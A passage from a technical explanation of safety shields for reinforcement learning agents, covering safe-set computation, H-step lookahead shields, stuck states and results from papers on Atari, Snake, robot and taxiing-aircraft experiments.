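On the road to the wall, a car at speed $v$ covers at least $v-1$ cells in its next step, even if it brakes. The first pass therefore adds every state with $d < v-1$. For the second pass, note that braking takes the car from $(d,v)$ to $(d-(v-1),\,v-1)$. The first pass added that state if $d-(v-1) < v-2$, so the second adds every state with

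$$d < (v-1)+(v-2)$$

As before, only braking needs checking. Each further pass adds one more term to the sum until the last term is 1, and the limit is $d < v(v-1)/2$. The bound $v(v-1)/2$ is the braking distance from the previous section. The algorithm was not given this formula, but derived it from the three actions and the rule against crashing.

The table shows how the set grows. Each entry is the distance below which the algorithm has marked a state by the end of that pass.

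| Speed | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

If the top speed is 5, the fifth pass changes nothing and the algorithm stops. If a state joins in pass $k$, the environment can force a violation from it within $k$ steps. For example, $(2,3)$ joins in pass 2, and a car in that state hits the wall within two steps.

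*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a running time linear in the size of the graph, which is the number of states plus the number of transitions between them. Rescanning every state in every pass would take longer, so the usual method keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that are still good. When a state joins the unsafe set, the program follows the transitions that lead into it, rules out the actions they belong to, and adds any state whose count has dropped to zero. This way, it handles each transition only once. A road with 1,000 cells and a top speed of 50 has about 51,000 states with three actions each, which an ordinary computer can process in a moment.

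### Dangerous and irrecoverable states

The states in $D$ that do not yet break the rule are dangerous, meaning that the environment can force a violation from them whatever the agent does. For the car, dangerous states are the same as irrecoverable ones because each action has only one outcome. The two differ when actions have several outcomes. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one of the drone's cells lies next to a building, and the wind may push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The cell is dangerous but not irrecoverable, because the wind might not push the drone into the building.

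Every irrecoverable state is dangerous, but a dangerous state may carry very little risk. Suppose the wind is random, and let $q$ be the smallest probability of any possible outcome in the model. From a state added in pass $k$, every action has a probability of at least $q$ of leading into the previous pass's set. So whatever the agent does, a violation follows within $k$ steps with probability at least $q^k$. This is more than zero, so no policy is entirely safe there. But with $q = 0.05$ and $k = 3$ the bound is only 1 in 8,000, and the algorithm marks such a state the same way it marks one where a crash is certain.

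### The check at run time

The finished shield has little to do while the agent is running. In state $s$ it allows

$$\{a : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W\}$$

This is the one-step check from the previous section, except that the dangerous states now count as violations too. For the car, the shield checks that the distance after the action is at least $v(v-1)/2$, where $v$ is the new speed. Where no formula exists, the shield can use a lookup table with one bit for each state and action. Checking one step is enough because the computation of $W$, which the designer runs once before training, already accounts for later steps.

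### Why the shield is correct and interferes least

The proof of correctness is an induction. Suppose the agent starts in $W$.

1. $W$ contains no violation states, because the algorithm put all of them in $D$ at the start.
2. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action. If it had none, each of its actions would have an outcome in $D$, and another pass would have added the state.
3. Every allowed action leads to a state in $W$, whatever the environment does.

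So the agent stays in $W$ forever, and the shield's list of actions never becomes empty.

The proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the play moves to a "paradise state", which counts as a win for the agent from then on. This is reasonable mathematically, since a shield can't guarantee safety against events outside its model. But every action is a winning one in the paradise state, so a shield built exactly to this recipe would stop blocking anything as soon as its model turned out to be wrong. An engineer would presumably want an alarm or a fallback policy instead.

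To show least interference, suppose the shield blocks action $a$. Then $a$ has an outcome in $D$, from which the environment can force a violation in a limited number of steps. Consider an environment that chooses uniformly at random among the responses the model allows. Whatever the agent does after taking $a$, the responses that lead to a violation have some chance of occurring. The agent's observations so far don't rule out this environment, so any shield that has to be correct in every environment the model allows must also block $a$.

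A given model therefore has only one best shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes it as the union of all correct shields, which allows an action if any correct shield does. This combination is safe because every action that a correct shield allows leads back into $W$, and from there the agent can follow any of the others.

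### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a small case. A hot-water tank holds up to 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and the agent cannot control how much. When the agent opens the inlet valve, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the three-second valve rule from the first section applies here to opening as well as closing. The agent's own task is to save energy, and it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

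Combining the valve rule with the model of the water level gives a game of 602 states. (This number fits six valve states, three open and three closed, at each of a hundred levels, plus one state for all violations and one paradise state.) The agent can win from most of the 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93. When the tank runs low, the shield forces the valve open until the level reaches 4.

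Both numbers come from the worst case over three seconds. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while none flows out. Opening it at 93 litres can raise the level to 99, which is within the rule, but opening it at 94 can raise the level to 100, which breaks it. Once closed, the valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away. Closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre, but closing it at 3 could leave none.

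A greedy shield would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because one second later the level is at most 99. If the level is 99 and the valve has been open for only one second, closing it breaks the three-second rule, and leaving it open may overflow the tank. This state is dangerous but not irrecoverable, because the level stays at 99 if exactly 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out.

Computing the shield took less than a second. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but considerably sooner with it.

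### What the model has to contain

The abstraction can leave out detail, but it must allow everything that can really happen. In the driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. This is enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn up to 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs about 23 pixels to turn parallel to a wall straight ahead. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, their shield used only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board, while the learning agent worked from images of the whole screen. The shield prevented all violations of the surfacing rules and did not change how well the agent learned.

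Leaving things out in this way makes exact computation feasible. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, the drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, so the safety game may be far smaller than the agent's learning environment. But if the model leaves out too much, the shield becomes overcautious.

Worst-case reasoning also shrinks the safe set, because the game doesn't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. A sensor that might fail at any step counts as one that always fails at the worst moment. The safe set may then be tiny or empty, even though the real system is safe enough to use. But if nobody has the data to estimate probabilities, or if even a rare violation is unacceptable, the worst case may be the only defensible assumption.

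### When the graph is too large

Even a linear-time computation is impractical if the graph is enormous, and the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with a column of ten cars. Every car except the leader is an agent that can hold its speed or change it by 2 metres per second at each step. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, and each gap between cars has to stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If the model records speeds in steps of 2 and gaps in whole metres, two neighbouring cars have about 51,000 joint states. All ten cars together have more than $10^{32}$, which is too many for any computer to list.

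Their solution is to give each car its own small shield, which uses only the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Without further assumptions, no safe shield exists for a car that has another behind it, because it can't stop that car from running into it, and after a collision it stands still and can't keep clear of the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each shield assume that the car behind won't hit its car, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The argument isn't circular, because the last car in the column has nothing behind it and so its shield needs no assumption. In their two case studies, splitting the problem up cut the computation time from hours to seconds. But the designer has to find guarantees that fit together.

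### Computing during operation

Another way to save work is to analyse only the states that the agent is about to reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) observe in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that many agents don't make a decision at every step. A service robot halfway along a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until the corridor ends. In the meantime, a computer can work out how safe each option at the next junction will be, allowing for every move that other robots might make before then. The computer doesn't have to build the full graph, so the environment can be large and can even change while the agent is operating.

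This online shield calculates the probability that each option leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, rather than computing the exact safe set. It assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after its choice, and blocks options that are much riskier than the safest one. The safest option always remains available, but the agent may still reach a state in which every option is risky if the danger lay beyond the steps that the shield examined.

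Könighofer and colleagues measured the computation time in a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake must avoid hitting its own body and the other snake. Looking ahead 17 steps or fewer never took more than a second. Looking ahead 20 steps took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially from there. Computing an earlier shield for a similar game in advance took about six hours for a horizon of 10 steps, though the two games differ in their details, so the comparison is only rough.

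The online method has no upper limit on its computation time, so the agent may reach a junction before the computation finishes. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent has a harmless alternative, such as waiting. For example, a robot at the end of a corridor can usually wait, but a car approaching a wall can't.

### Continuous states

The algorithm so far relies on a finite list of states, but physical positions and speeds are real numbers, so no program can go through them one by one. Designers can divide the space into a grid and treat each cell as one state, but with 100 divisions per variable, six variables give $10^{12}$ cells. Six continuous dimensions is also the practical limit for solving the equivalent equations numerically, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

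In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) reason about formulas instead of cells. They call a shield proper if it never runs out of safe actions, and a set of rules realizable if a proper shield exists for it. A program checks whether the rules are realizable before anyone uses the shield. If the check fails, the designer has to change the rules or the system.

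Rules that look harmless individually can fail this check. Kim and colleagues consider a rule that stops a robot from going around in circles by requiring it to stay out of a region for the next $i$ steps after visiting it. Suppose there are only two regions, A and B, and $i = 2$. A robot that starts in A must move to B, where it has no permitted action because it can neither stay in B nor return to A. With three regions, all within one step of each other, the robot can cycle through them forever, so the rule is realizable.

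No program can decide realizability for every set of rules that involve real numbers and refer to the past. These rules use an operator that refers to a variable's previous value. Nesting it gives the rules unlimited memory, so the check may run forever. Kim and colleagues prove that a designer can remove the operator if the current state and action fully determine the next values of the variables that the rules look ahead to. They call the rules that meet this condition the anticipation fragment, and the check always finishes for them. The condition excludes environments where wind or other random influences affect those variables.

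They applied the method to a robot that has to cross an unknown area using only a laser scanner. Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. They report that the shield made the robot safe with little effect on its success rate. The robot has no momentum, so it can always avoid stationary obstacles by staying where it is, which makes the task easier. The realizability check matters mainly when the designer adds rules, such as the one against going in circles, under which standing still may be a violation.

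### Whether a far-sighted shield costs performance

A shield with an exact safe set blocks actions long before anything goes wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a shield need not reduce performance in the long run. Their result addresses a common objection, that blocking actions so early must hurt performance because the agent can't explore freely and may never find the best policy. Control engineers have also seen agents repeatedly propose unsafe actions that the safety filter then overrides, which makes the system jerk back and forth.

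Their theorem concerns a "perfect" safety filter, a function $\phi$ that takes the state $s$ and the proposed action $a$ and returns the action to execute. For every state in the safe set $W$, it has two properties:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action, meaning that all of its possible outcomes lie in $W$.
- If $a$ is already safe, then $\phi(s,a) = a$.

The filter is a post-shield built from the exact safe set. The agent learns in a filtered environment without needing to know that the filter exists. It proposes $a$, the filter executes $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent receives the reward for the executed action as though $a$ had earned it.

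The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever actions it proposes. Second, any learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one. Third, if the learned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter in the real environment achieves a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's value.

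The third part answers the objection, and its proof rests on one equation. Let $V(s')$ be the value of the next state $s'$. The best value that the agent can get from $s$ in the filtered environment is the left-hand side of

$$\max_{a \in A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

where $A$ contains all actions and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ only the safe ones. The right-hand side is the best value for an agent that chooses among safe actions only. The two are equal because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe action reachable. Since the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation for $V$ has only one solution, so the best values in the two settings are identical.

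The theorem assumes that

- the safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it,
- the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time,
- the rewards are bounded, and
- a perfect filter exists and the designer has it.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because it requires the exact safe set, which is hard to compute. If the filter is safe but overcautious, the same argument shows only that the agent can approach the best policy the filter permits. Suppose the car earns its reward by parking right against the wall. It can do this under an exact shield, but not under the three-cell margin from the previous section, however long it trains. The theorem doesn't cover greedy shields, because in some states they have no safe action to return.

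The theorem also compares the agent only with the best *safe* policy, and an agent that is allowed to crash occasionally might earn more reward. It covers the end result of training but not how long the agent takes to get there. Convergence still depends on the learning algorithm's original conditions, such as sufficient exploration.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In Goal, a small two-wheeled robot drives to a target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a square wall. The robot's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, too many for an exact computation, so the filters were approximations that relied on neural networks. One used a learned estimate of whether the state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action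 followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated robot could stop without a violation. A stationary robot is safe in these tasks, so a successful stop in the simulation shows that the robot can still avoid a violation after taking the action.

Over five runs of each task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The filter with the learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter: the same learning algorithm with episodes that ended at the first violation, and a well-known algorithm that limits expected cost. The filtered agents' final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agents. On Circle, the agent with the simulation-based filter also learned much faster, probably because driving fast near a wall causes many crashes, and the filter prevented that wasted experience.

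These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The simulation-based filter can refuse a safe action if its fallback policy fails to stop the robot in time when a better one would have. The tasks also involve little conflict between safety and reward, because the circle lies inside the wall and a robot that hits something loses the rest of its episode. The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. Training the fallback policy took 2 million steps in the simulator, presumably with many collisions. The designer can reuse the simulation-based filter for other tasks as long as the robot and the safety rule stay the same.

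Like any shield, the filter has to stay on after training, and the Snake experiments show how much this matters. Könighofer and colleagues trained versions of an agent to win by cutting off the other snake, a risky strategy. Some versions also received a penalty in training for every action the shield blocked. Each version then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
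|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield did best, because it had learned from collisions. Penalties for blocked actions reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of looking ahead, because the shield penalises an action several steps before the collision it might cause, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what the danger was.

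## Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A designer who can't compute the exact safe set can have the shield search a few steps ahead from the agent's current state. The online shield that Könighofer and colleagues built for Snake works this way. The number of steps needed depends on how long a violation can take to occur after it becomes unavoidable.

### The H-step shield

An H-step shield allows an action if the agent can follow it with further actions that keep all of the next $H$ states free of violations. In an environment without chance or opponents, the allowed actions in state $s$ are

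$$A_H(s) = \{a_1 : \text{some } a_2, \dots, a_H \text{ give } s_1, \dots, s_H \notin B\}$$

where $s_1 = T(s, a_1)$, $s_2 = T(s_1, a_2)$ and so on. The number $H$ is the lookahead horizon. If $H = 1$, there are no further actions to choose, and the condition shrinks to $T(s,a_1) \notin B$. The greedy shield is therefore the H-step shield with a horizon of 1.

When the car is five cells from the wall at speed 3, each extra step of lookahead catches one more mistake. The second column shows the car's path if it brakes at every step after the first, which gives it the best chance of avoiding the wall.

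| First action | States that follow | $H=1$ | $H=2$ | $H=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | $(3,2)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$ | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Coast | $(2,3)$, $(0,2)$, $(-1,1)$ | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Accelerate | $(1,4)$, $(-2,3)$ | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |

With $H=2$, the shield detects the crash that follows acceleration. If the agent coasts, it hits the wall one step later, so detecting that crash requires a horizon of 3.

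When actions have several possible outcomes, the agent needs a strategy, which specifies what to do after each outcome, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. The shield allows an action if some strategy avoids violations for $H$ steps whatever the environment does. In the backward computation from the previous section, each pass extends the lookahead by one step, so an $H$-step shield blocks exactly the actions that might lead into the set computed after $H-1$ passes. It gives the same answers as the exact algorithm stopped at that point, but computes them only for states near the agent.

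An $H$-step shield with a correct model never blocks an action that the exact shield would allow, because an agent that can avoid violations forever can also avoid them for $H$ steps. Its only possible mistake is to allow actions that the exact shield would block, and it allows fewer of these as $H$ grows.

### How far is far enough

On the road to the wall, a horizon $H$ equal to the car's top speed $V$ is always enough. Suppose the action under review leaves the car at speed $v$. If the car then brakes at every step, it moves only during the first $v-1$ braking steps, so any crash must happen by then. Counting the action under review, the crash comes within $v$ steps. Since $v$ is at most $V$, a shield with $H = V$ detects every unavoidable crash.

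A horizon shorter than $V$ isn't enough, because a car that coasts at top speed and ends up one cell short of its braking distance hits the wall on step $V$, the last step of its slowdown. For example, with a top speed of 3, the car at $(5,3)$ coasts to $(2,3)$, one cell short, and crashes on the third step. The table of passes in the previous section shows the same result for a top speed of 5, where the set stopped growing after the fourth pass, which corresponds to $H = 5$.

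The same reasoning works in other environments if braking time gives way to a more general quantity. The delay of an irrecoverable state is the largest number of steps by which the agent can postpone the violation. The state $(2,3)$ has a delay of 2, since braking brings the crash on the second step and anything else brings it sooner. Let $D$ be the longest delay of any irrecoverable state. Then a shield with $H > D$ makes no mistakes at all:

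- If an action leads to an irrecoverable state, a violation follows within $D$ further steps. That is at most $D+1$ steps from now, which lies within the horizon, so the shield blocks the action.
- If an action leads to a recoverable state, some continuation avoids violations forever, so the shield allows it.

With $H$ equal to $D$ or less, the shield approves any action that leads to the state with the longest delay.

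In an environment with finitely many states, $D$ is always finite. An agent postponing a violation can't visit the same state twice, because it could then repeat the loop forever and the state would be recoverable. So no delay is longer than the number of irrecoverable states, though that number may be very large. In Goodall and Belardinelli's example, the robot's delay is as long as the conveyor belt that carries it to the acid, and a designer can't determine that length from the robot's immediate surroundings.

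With continuous states, there may be no upper limit on the delay before an unavoidable violation occurs. For example, suppose that running a rotor above its rated speed starts a crack whose length is proportional to the excess speed. The crack then doubles in length at every step, whatever the agent does, and the rotor breaks when the crack reaches one centimetre. Every crack eventually breaks the rotor, but halving the initial length delays the break by one step. A shield with a horizon of 10 detects the danger only if the new crack is at least 1/512 of a centimetre long, so it approves any excess speed that starts a shorter one. A longer horizon detects shorter cracks, but for every $H$ there is an excess speed small enough to go undetected.

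Thomas and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that there is a number $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches a violation within $H^*$ steps. They think this is realistic because the time it takes to stop a car limits how far ahead a driver has to look to foresee a collision.

They use the assumption to set a penalty instead of a shield. After a violation, the agent in their mathematical model stays where it is and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. The question is how large $C$ must be for the best policy never to choose an action that makes a violation unavoidable. In the worst case, such an action earns the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts, while the safe alternative earns only the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, forever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

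$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

A long delay also weakens a penalty, because the discount factor shrinks punishments that come later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty $C$ has to exceed about 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10, 1.7 if it is 100, and 23,000 if it is 1,000.

In practice, the designer doesn't know $H^*$. Thomas and colleagues tried simulated futures of 5 and 10 steps on four walking and running robots, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout. They couldn't pick a very large number because their algorithm learns its model of the robot from data, and the model's errors build up with each step. They also sketched, but didn't test, a version of the assumption for environments with randomness. In that version, an action with a high enough lifetime risk of violation must also carry some minimum risk within the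 next $H$ steps, whatever the agent does afterwards.

The delay in steps also depends on how often the agent acts. A car that needs three seconds to stop has a delay of about 3 steps if it makes one decision per second and about 30 if it makes ten.

### Bounded prescience in Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) reports the most thorough test of a plain H-step shield. Atari games suit this test because the emulator that runs them is a perfect model. Nobody knows the rules of motion inside the game, but a program can save the game's state, try a few moves, see what happens, and return to the saved state. The games are deterministic apart from how they start.

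They first wrote 43 safety properties for about thirty games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, while others apply to only one game. In Boxing, the agent must not get knocked out, which happens when the opponent has landed 100 hits. In Assault, it must not fire so often that its gun overheats. The program detects violations from the life counter or the score. Where neither helps, it checks the colour of particular pixels, such as those of the heat bar in Assault.

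Two groups of properties, "shallow" and "minimal", overlap with this list. A property is shallow if, at some point in the ten frames before any violation, the agent still had a strategy that would have avoided violating that property, considered on its own. A property is minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to score even 10% of what a human player scores.

The test covered seven agents trained with five well-known learning algorithms. Each game ran for a varying number of frames before the agent took over, which gave 30 starting conditions per game. An agent satisfied a property if it did not violate it in any of the 30 runs. Everything after the start is deterministic, so the 30 runs cover every case these starting conditions allow, and the result is a proof for those cases.

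Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed. Every agent failed on the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties, 3 of them minimal, held for all agents. In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Every agent let the gun in Assault overheat, although preventing this only requires the agent to stop firing one frame before the limit. Safety and score were correlated (0.69), but training for score evidently doesn't teach agents many things that a human player would find obvious.

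Then came the shield. Before each move it

1. assumes that the agent's own policy is safe and plays it forward for $H$ steps,
2. lets the agent's move through if no violation occurs,
3. otherwise goes back and tries other sequences of moves until it finds one without a violation, preferring first moves that the agent rates highly, and
4. gives up if no sequence works, and lets the agent's original move through.

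The shield also stores the unsafe paths it has found so that it doesn't have to search them again at the next step. If every sequence of $H$ moves contains a violation and the game is deterministic, the agent will violate the property within $H$ steps whatever it does, so giving up doesn't affect whether a violation occurs.

Giacobbe and Kroening tested the shield with $H=5$ on two of the agents, DQN and IQN. Both are neural networks that estimate the value of each possible move, which gives the ranking needed in step 3. With the shield and no further training, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties in every run. A horizon of 3 was enough for the simple properties the agents had been violating. The shield also eliminated the violations of some harder properties that an agent had satisfied in most but not all runs.

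The shield had no measurable effect on the rest. With DQN, 26 of the 43 properties had no safe runs with or without the shield, even though it could foresee the next five steps perfectly. With IQN, the number was 21.

That figure somewhat understates the shield's benefit, because a run counts as unsafe after a single violation, even if the shield saved nine of the agent's ten lives. But it fits the theory well. The shield removed violations completely where their causes lay within the horizon, and a few well-timed corrections were enough where the agent was already close to safe. Elsewhere, the agent had presumably entered a state from which it could not avoid a violation while that violation was still beyond the shield's horizon.

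One property of Bowling is that the player must not miss all the pins. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball rolls past the pins, so the delay is hundreds of frames long. Hitting at least one pin isn't hard, and the property is minimal, since a player who keeps missing can't score. But whether an H-step shield can prevent a violation depends on the delay, and hardly on the difficulty of the task. Keeping a gun cool is also easy, but its delay is only about one frame, while the delay in Bowling is too long for this kind of search to cover.

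Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because with $n$ actions per step there are up to $n^H$ sequences to try over a horizon of $H$ steps. An Atari game has 18 actions, so a horizon of 3 means up to 5,832 sequences, a horizon of 5 about 1.9 million, and a horizon of 10 about 3.6 trillion. For a horizon of 200, the maximum number of sequences has 252 digits.

However, the worst case is rare. Giacobbe and Kroening call the overhead minimal, because the shield plays out only one sequence as long as the agent's own policy is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli call it substantial even at $H=5$. Both can be right, because the overhead depends on the agent. An agent at the start of training, when a shield is most useful, would trigger the search often, while a well-trained agent seldom does.

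Shielding raised the agents' scores only marginally. Giacobbe and Kroening infer that ordinary training doesn't remove the violations because an agent gets almost no extra reward for avoiding them.

### Stuck states

A shield whose horizon is too short eventually reaches a state where it blocks every action. With $H=2$, for example, the shield lets the car coast from $(5,3)$ to $(2,3)$. From $(2,3)$, every action leads to a crash within two steps, so the shield blocks them all.

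*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) calls this a stuck state, meaning a state that is not a violation but in which the shield allows no actions. In a deterministic environment, an $H$-step shield gets stuck at the first irrecoverable state whose delay is $H$ or less, so a longer horizon gives an earlier warning. The greedy shield runs out of actions one step before the latest time the crash can happen, and an $H$-step shield runs out $H$ steps before it. By then, no action available to the agent in the model can prevent the crash, but a human operator or an emergency system outside the model may still have time to act.

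For each action, their shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation over a fixed number of steps, and allows the action if this risk is at most $\lambda$. Because the risk is averaged over outcomes, the agent can get stuck in a second way. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10%, and an action leads 99% of the time to a state where even the safest choice carries a 10.1% risk, and otherwise to a state with no risk. The action's risk is $0.99 \times 10.1\%$, or just under 10%, so the shield allows it. But 99% of the time, the agent then reaches a state where every action is over the limit. Scarbro and colleagues construct a chain of states in which the probability of getting stuck can be made arbitrarily close to 1. So there can be no general guarantee that a shield of this kind will rarely get stuck, and designers have to check each system separately.

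A shield can run out of acceptable actions in a third way, when it is uncertain about the current state. In the case study, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator standing in for the aircraft. A neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. Because the network makes mistakes, a statistical method called conformal prediction turns each estimate into a set of possible states. The method uses pictures with known answers to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. If the aircraft might be too far left or too far right, there may be no such action.

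The model has 15 states (five positions across the taxiway and three headings) and three actions: left, right and straight on. The shield looks five steps ahead. Scarbro and colleagues calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway or turn too far, to get stuck, or to complete a run of up to 30 steps without either. Requiring a higher probability that the set contained the true state made failures rarer, but it also enlarged the sets, so the aircraft got stuck more often. Lowering the permitted risk also made it get stuck more often. At 95%, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that trusted the network's single best estimate. At higher settings, it got stuck so often that the ordinary shield, which always allowed at least one action, led to more completed runs. Part of the drop in failures at those settings therefore came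 from the aircraft stopping before it could fail, rather than from better driving.

Systems differ in what they do once the list is empty:

| System | What happens when no action passes the check |
|---|---|
| Giacobbe and Kroening | The agent's original choice goes through |
| Könighofer and colleagues, with a fixed risk limit | The shield picks the safest action available |
| Scarbro and colleagues | Autonomous control ends, and the system aborts or a person takes over |

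The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent slightly more choice when no action meets the risk limit. It allows every action whose chance of staying safe is within a small margin $\kappa$ of the highest available.

The Snake shield always allows at least one action because it compares each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed limit. But Scarbro and colleagues object that this type of shield can't guarantee any overall level of safety, since even the safest action may be very unsafe. A fixed limit makes such a guarantee possible, but it can leave the agent in states where no action is allowed.

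The best response depends on the machine. Stopping makes sense for an aircraft on a taxiway but is impossible in the air. Letting the agent's own action through is harmless in Atari, where all violations are equally bad, but it would be a poor rule for the car. At $(2,3)$ a crash is certain, but the car hits the wall at speed 1 if it brakes and at speed 3 if it coasts.

### What a longer horizon buys and costs

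Each extra step of lookahead gives the car a definite benefit. In this example, the car has a top speed of 5 and brakes fully whenever the shield allows no action. The second column gives the shortest distance from the wall at which the shield lets the car coast at speed 5. The shortest distance that is actually safe is 15 cells.

| $H$ | Allows coasting at speed 5 from | Worst possible crash speed | Sequences of actions |
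|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 cells | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 cells | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 cells | 1 | 81 |
| 5 | 15 cells | No crash | 243 |

Each step added to the horizon lowers the worst crash speed by one, because the last action the shield approves leaves room for at least $H-1$ steps of braking without a crash, and the car slows further in the step that hits the wall. The gain in distance shrinks from four cells to one as the horizon grows, while the number of sequences triples with each added step. Beyond $H=5$, the computation keeps increasing but the shield's decisions no longer change. A horizon shorter than the longest delay can therefore still be useful if some violations are worse than others, but if any violation is intolerable, the horizon must cover the longest delay.

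When different action sequences lead to the same state, the program needs to examine that state only once, so the number of sequences overstates the work. For example, a car that brakes and then accelerates may end up at the same distance and speed as it would after another sequence. After 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences but at most about 17,000 combinations of distance and speed. Merging identical states probably helps much less in an Atari game, where the state includes 128 bytes of memory and various timers, so two different histories seldom produce exactly the same state.

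A limited horizon can be useful even when computation is unlimited. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) points out that in environments with chance, the probability of a violation in the long run is often 1. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of one in a thousand, a violation will eventually happen whatever the agent does, so a shield that looks infinitely far ahead gives every action a violation probability of 1. Over the next ten steps, though, one action may be far riskier than another. A limited horizon also keeps the model small, because opponents too far away to reach the agent within $H$ steps can be left out. However, the guarantee covers only those $H$ steps.

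Nor does a longer horizon always strengthen the guarantee over a whole run. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the agent starts in a state with an allowed action and never gets stuck, its risk of a violation over $N$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^N$$

This bound does not depend on how far the shield looks ahead. Consider an agent with two actions, one harmless and one that causes a violation with probability $\lambda$. Whatever its horizon, the shield allows the risky action at every step, because it calculates risk as if the agent will choose the harmless action from then on. An agent that keeps choosing the risky action reaches the bound exactly. If $\lambda$ is 10%, its risk of a violation over 30 steps is about 96%. Looking further ahead may still help in some systems, for example by making the stuck states unreachable.

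When a neural network predicts safety over $H$ steps, a longer horizon can make the shield overcautious, which never happens with an exact search. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained such a network for a simulated four-legged robot. Networks with longer horizons caught more of the falls that develop over several steps, but they were harder to train and could become too conservative when conditions changed. One likely reason is that the network learns from whether the robot fell within $H$ steps, even if the fall was avoidable. Over a long horizon, many falls result from a later mistake rather than from the starting state, and Ju and colleagues give distant falls less weight for a similar reason.

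An exact search avoids that confusion, but it must look as far ahead as the longest delay to show that an action will remain safe after the steps it searched. It can stop sooner if it reaches a state the designer already knows is safe, such as a car at a standstill.

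## One-step checks that guarantee long-term safety

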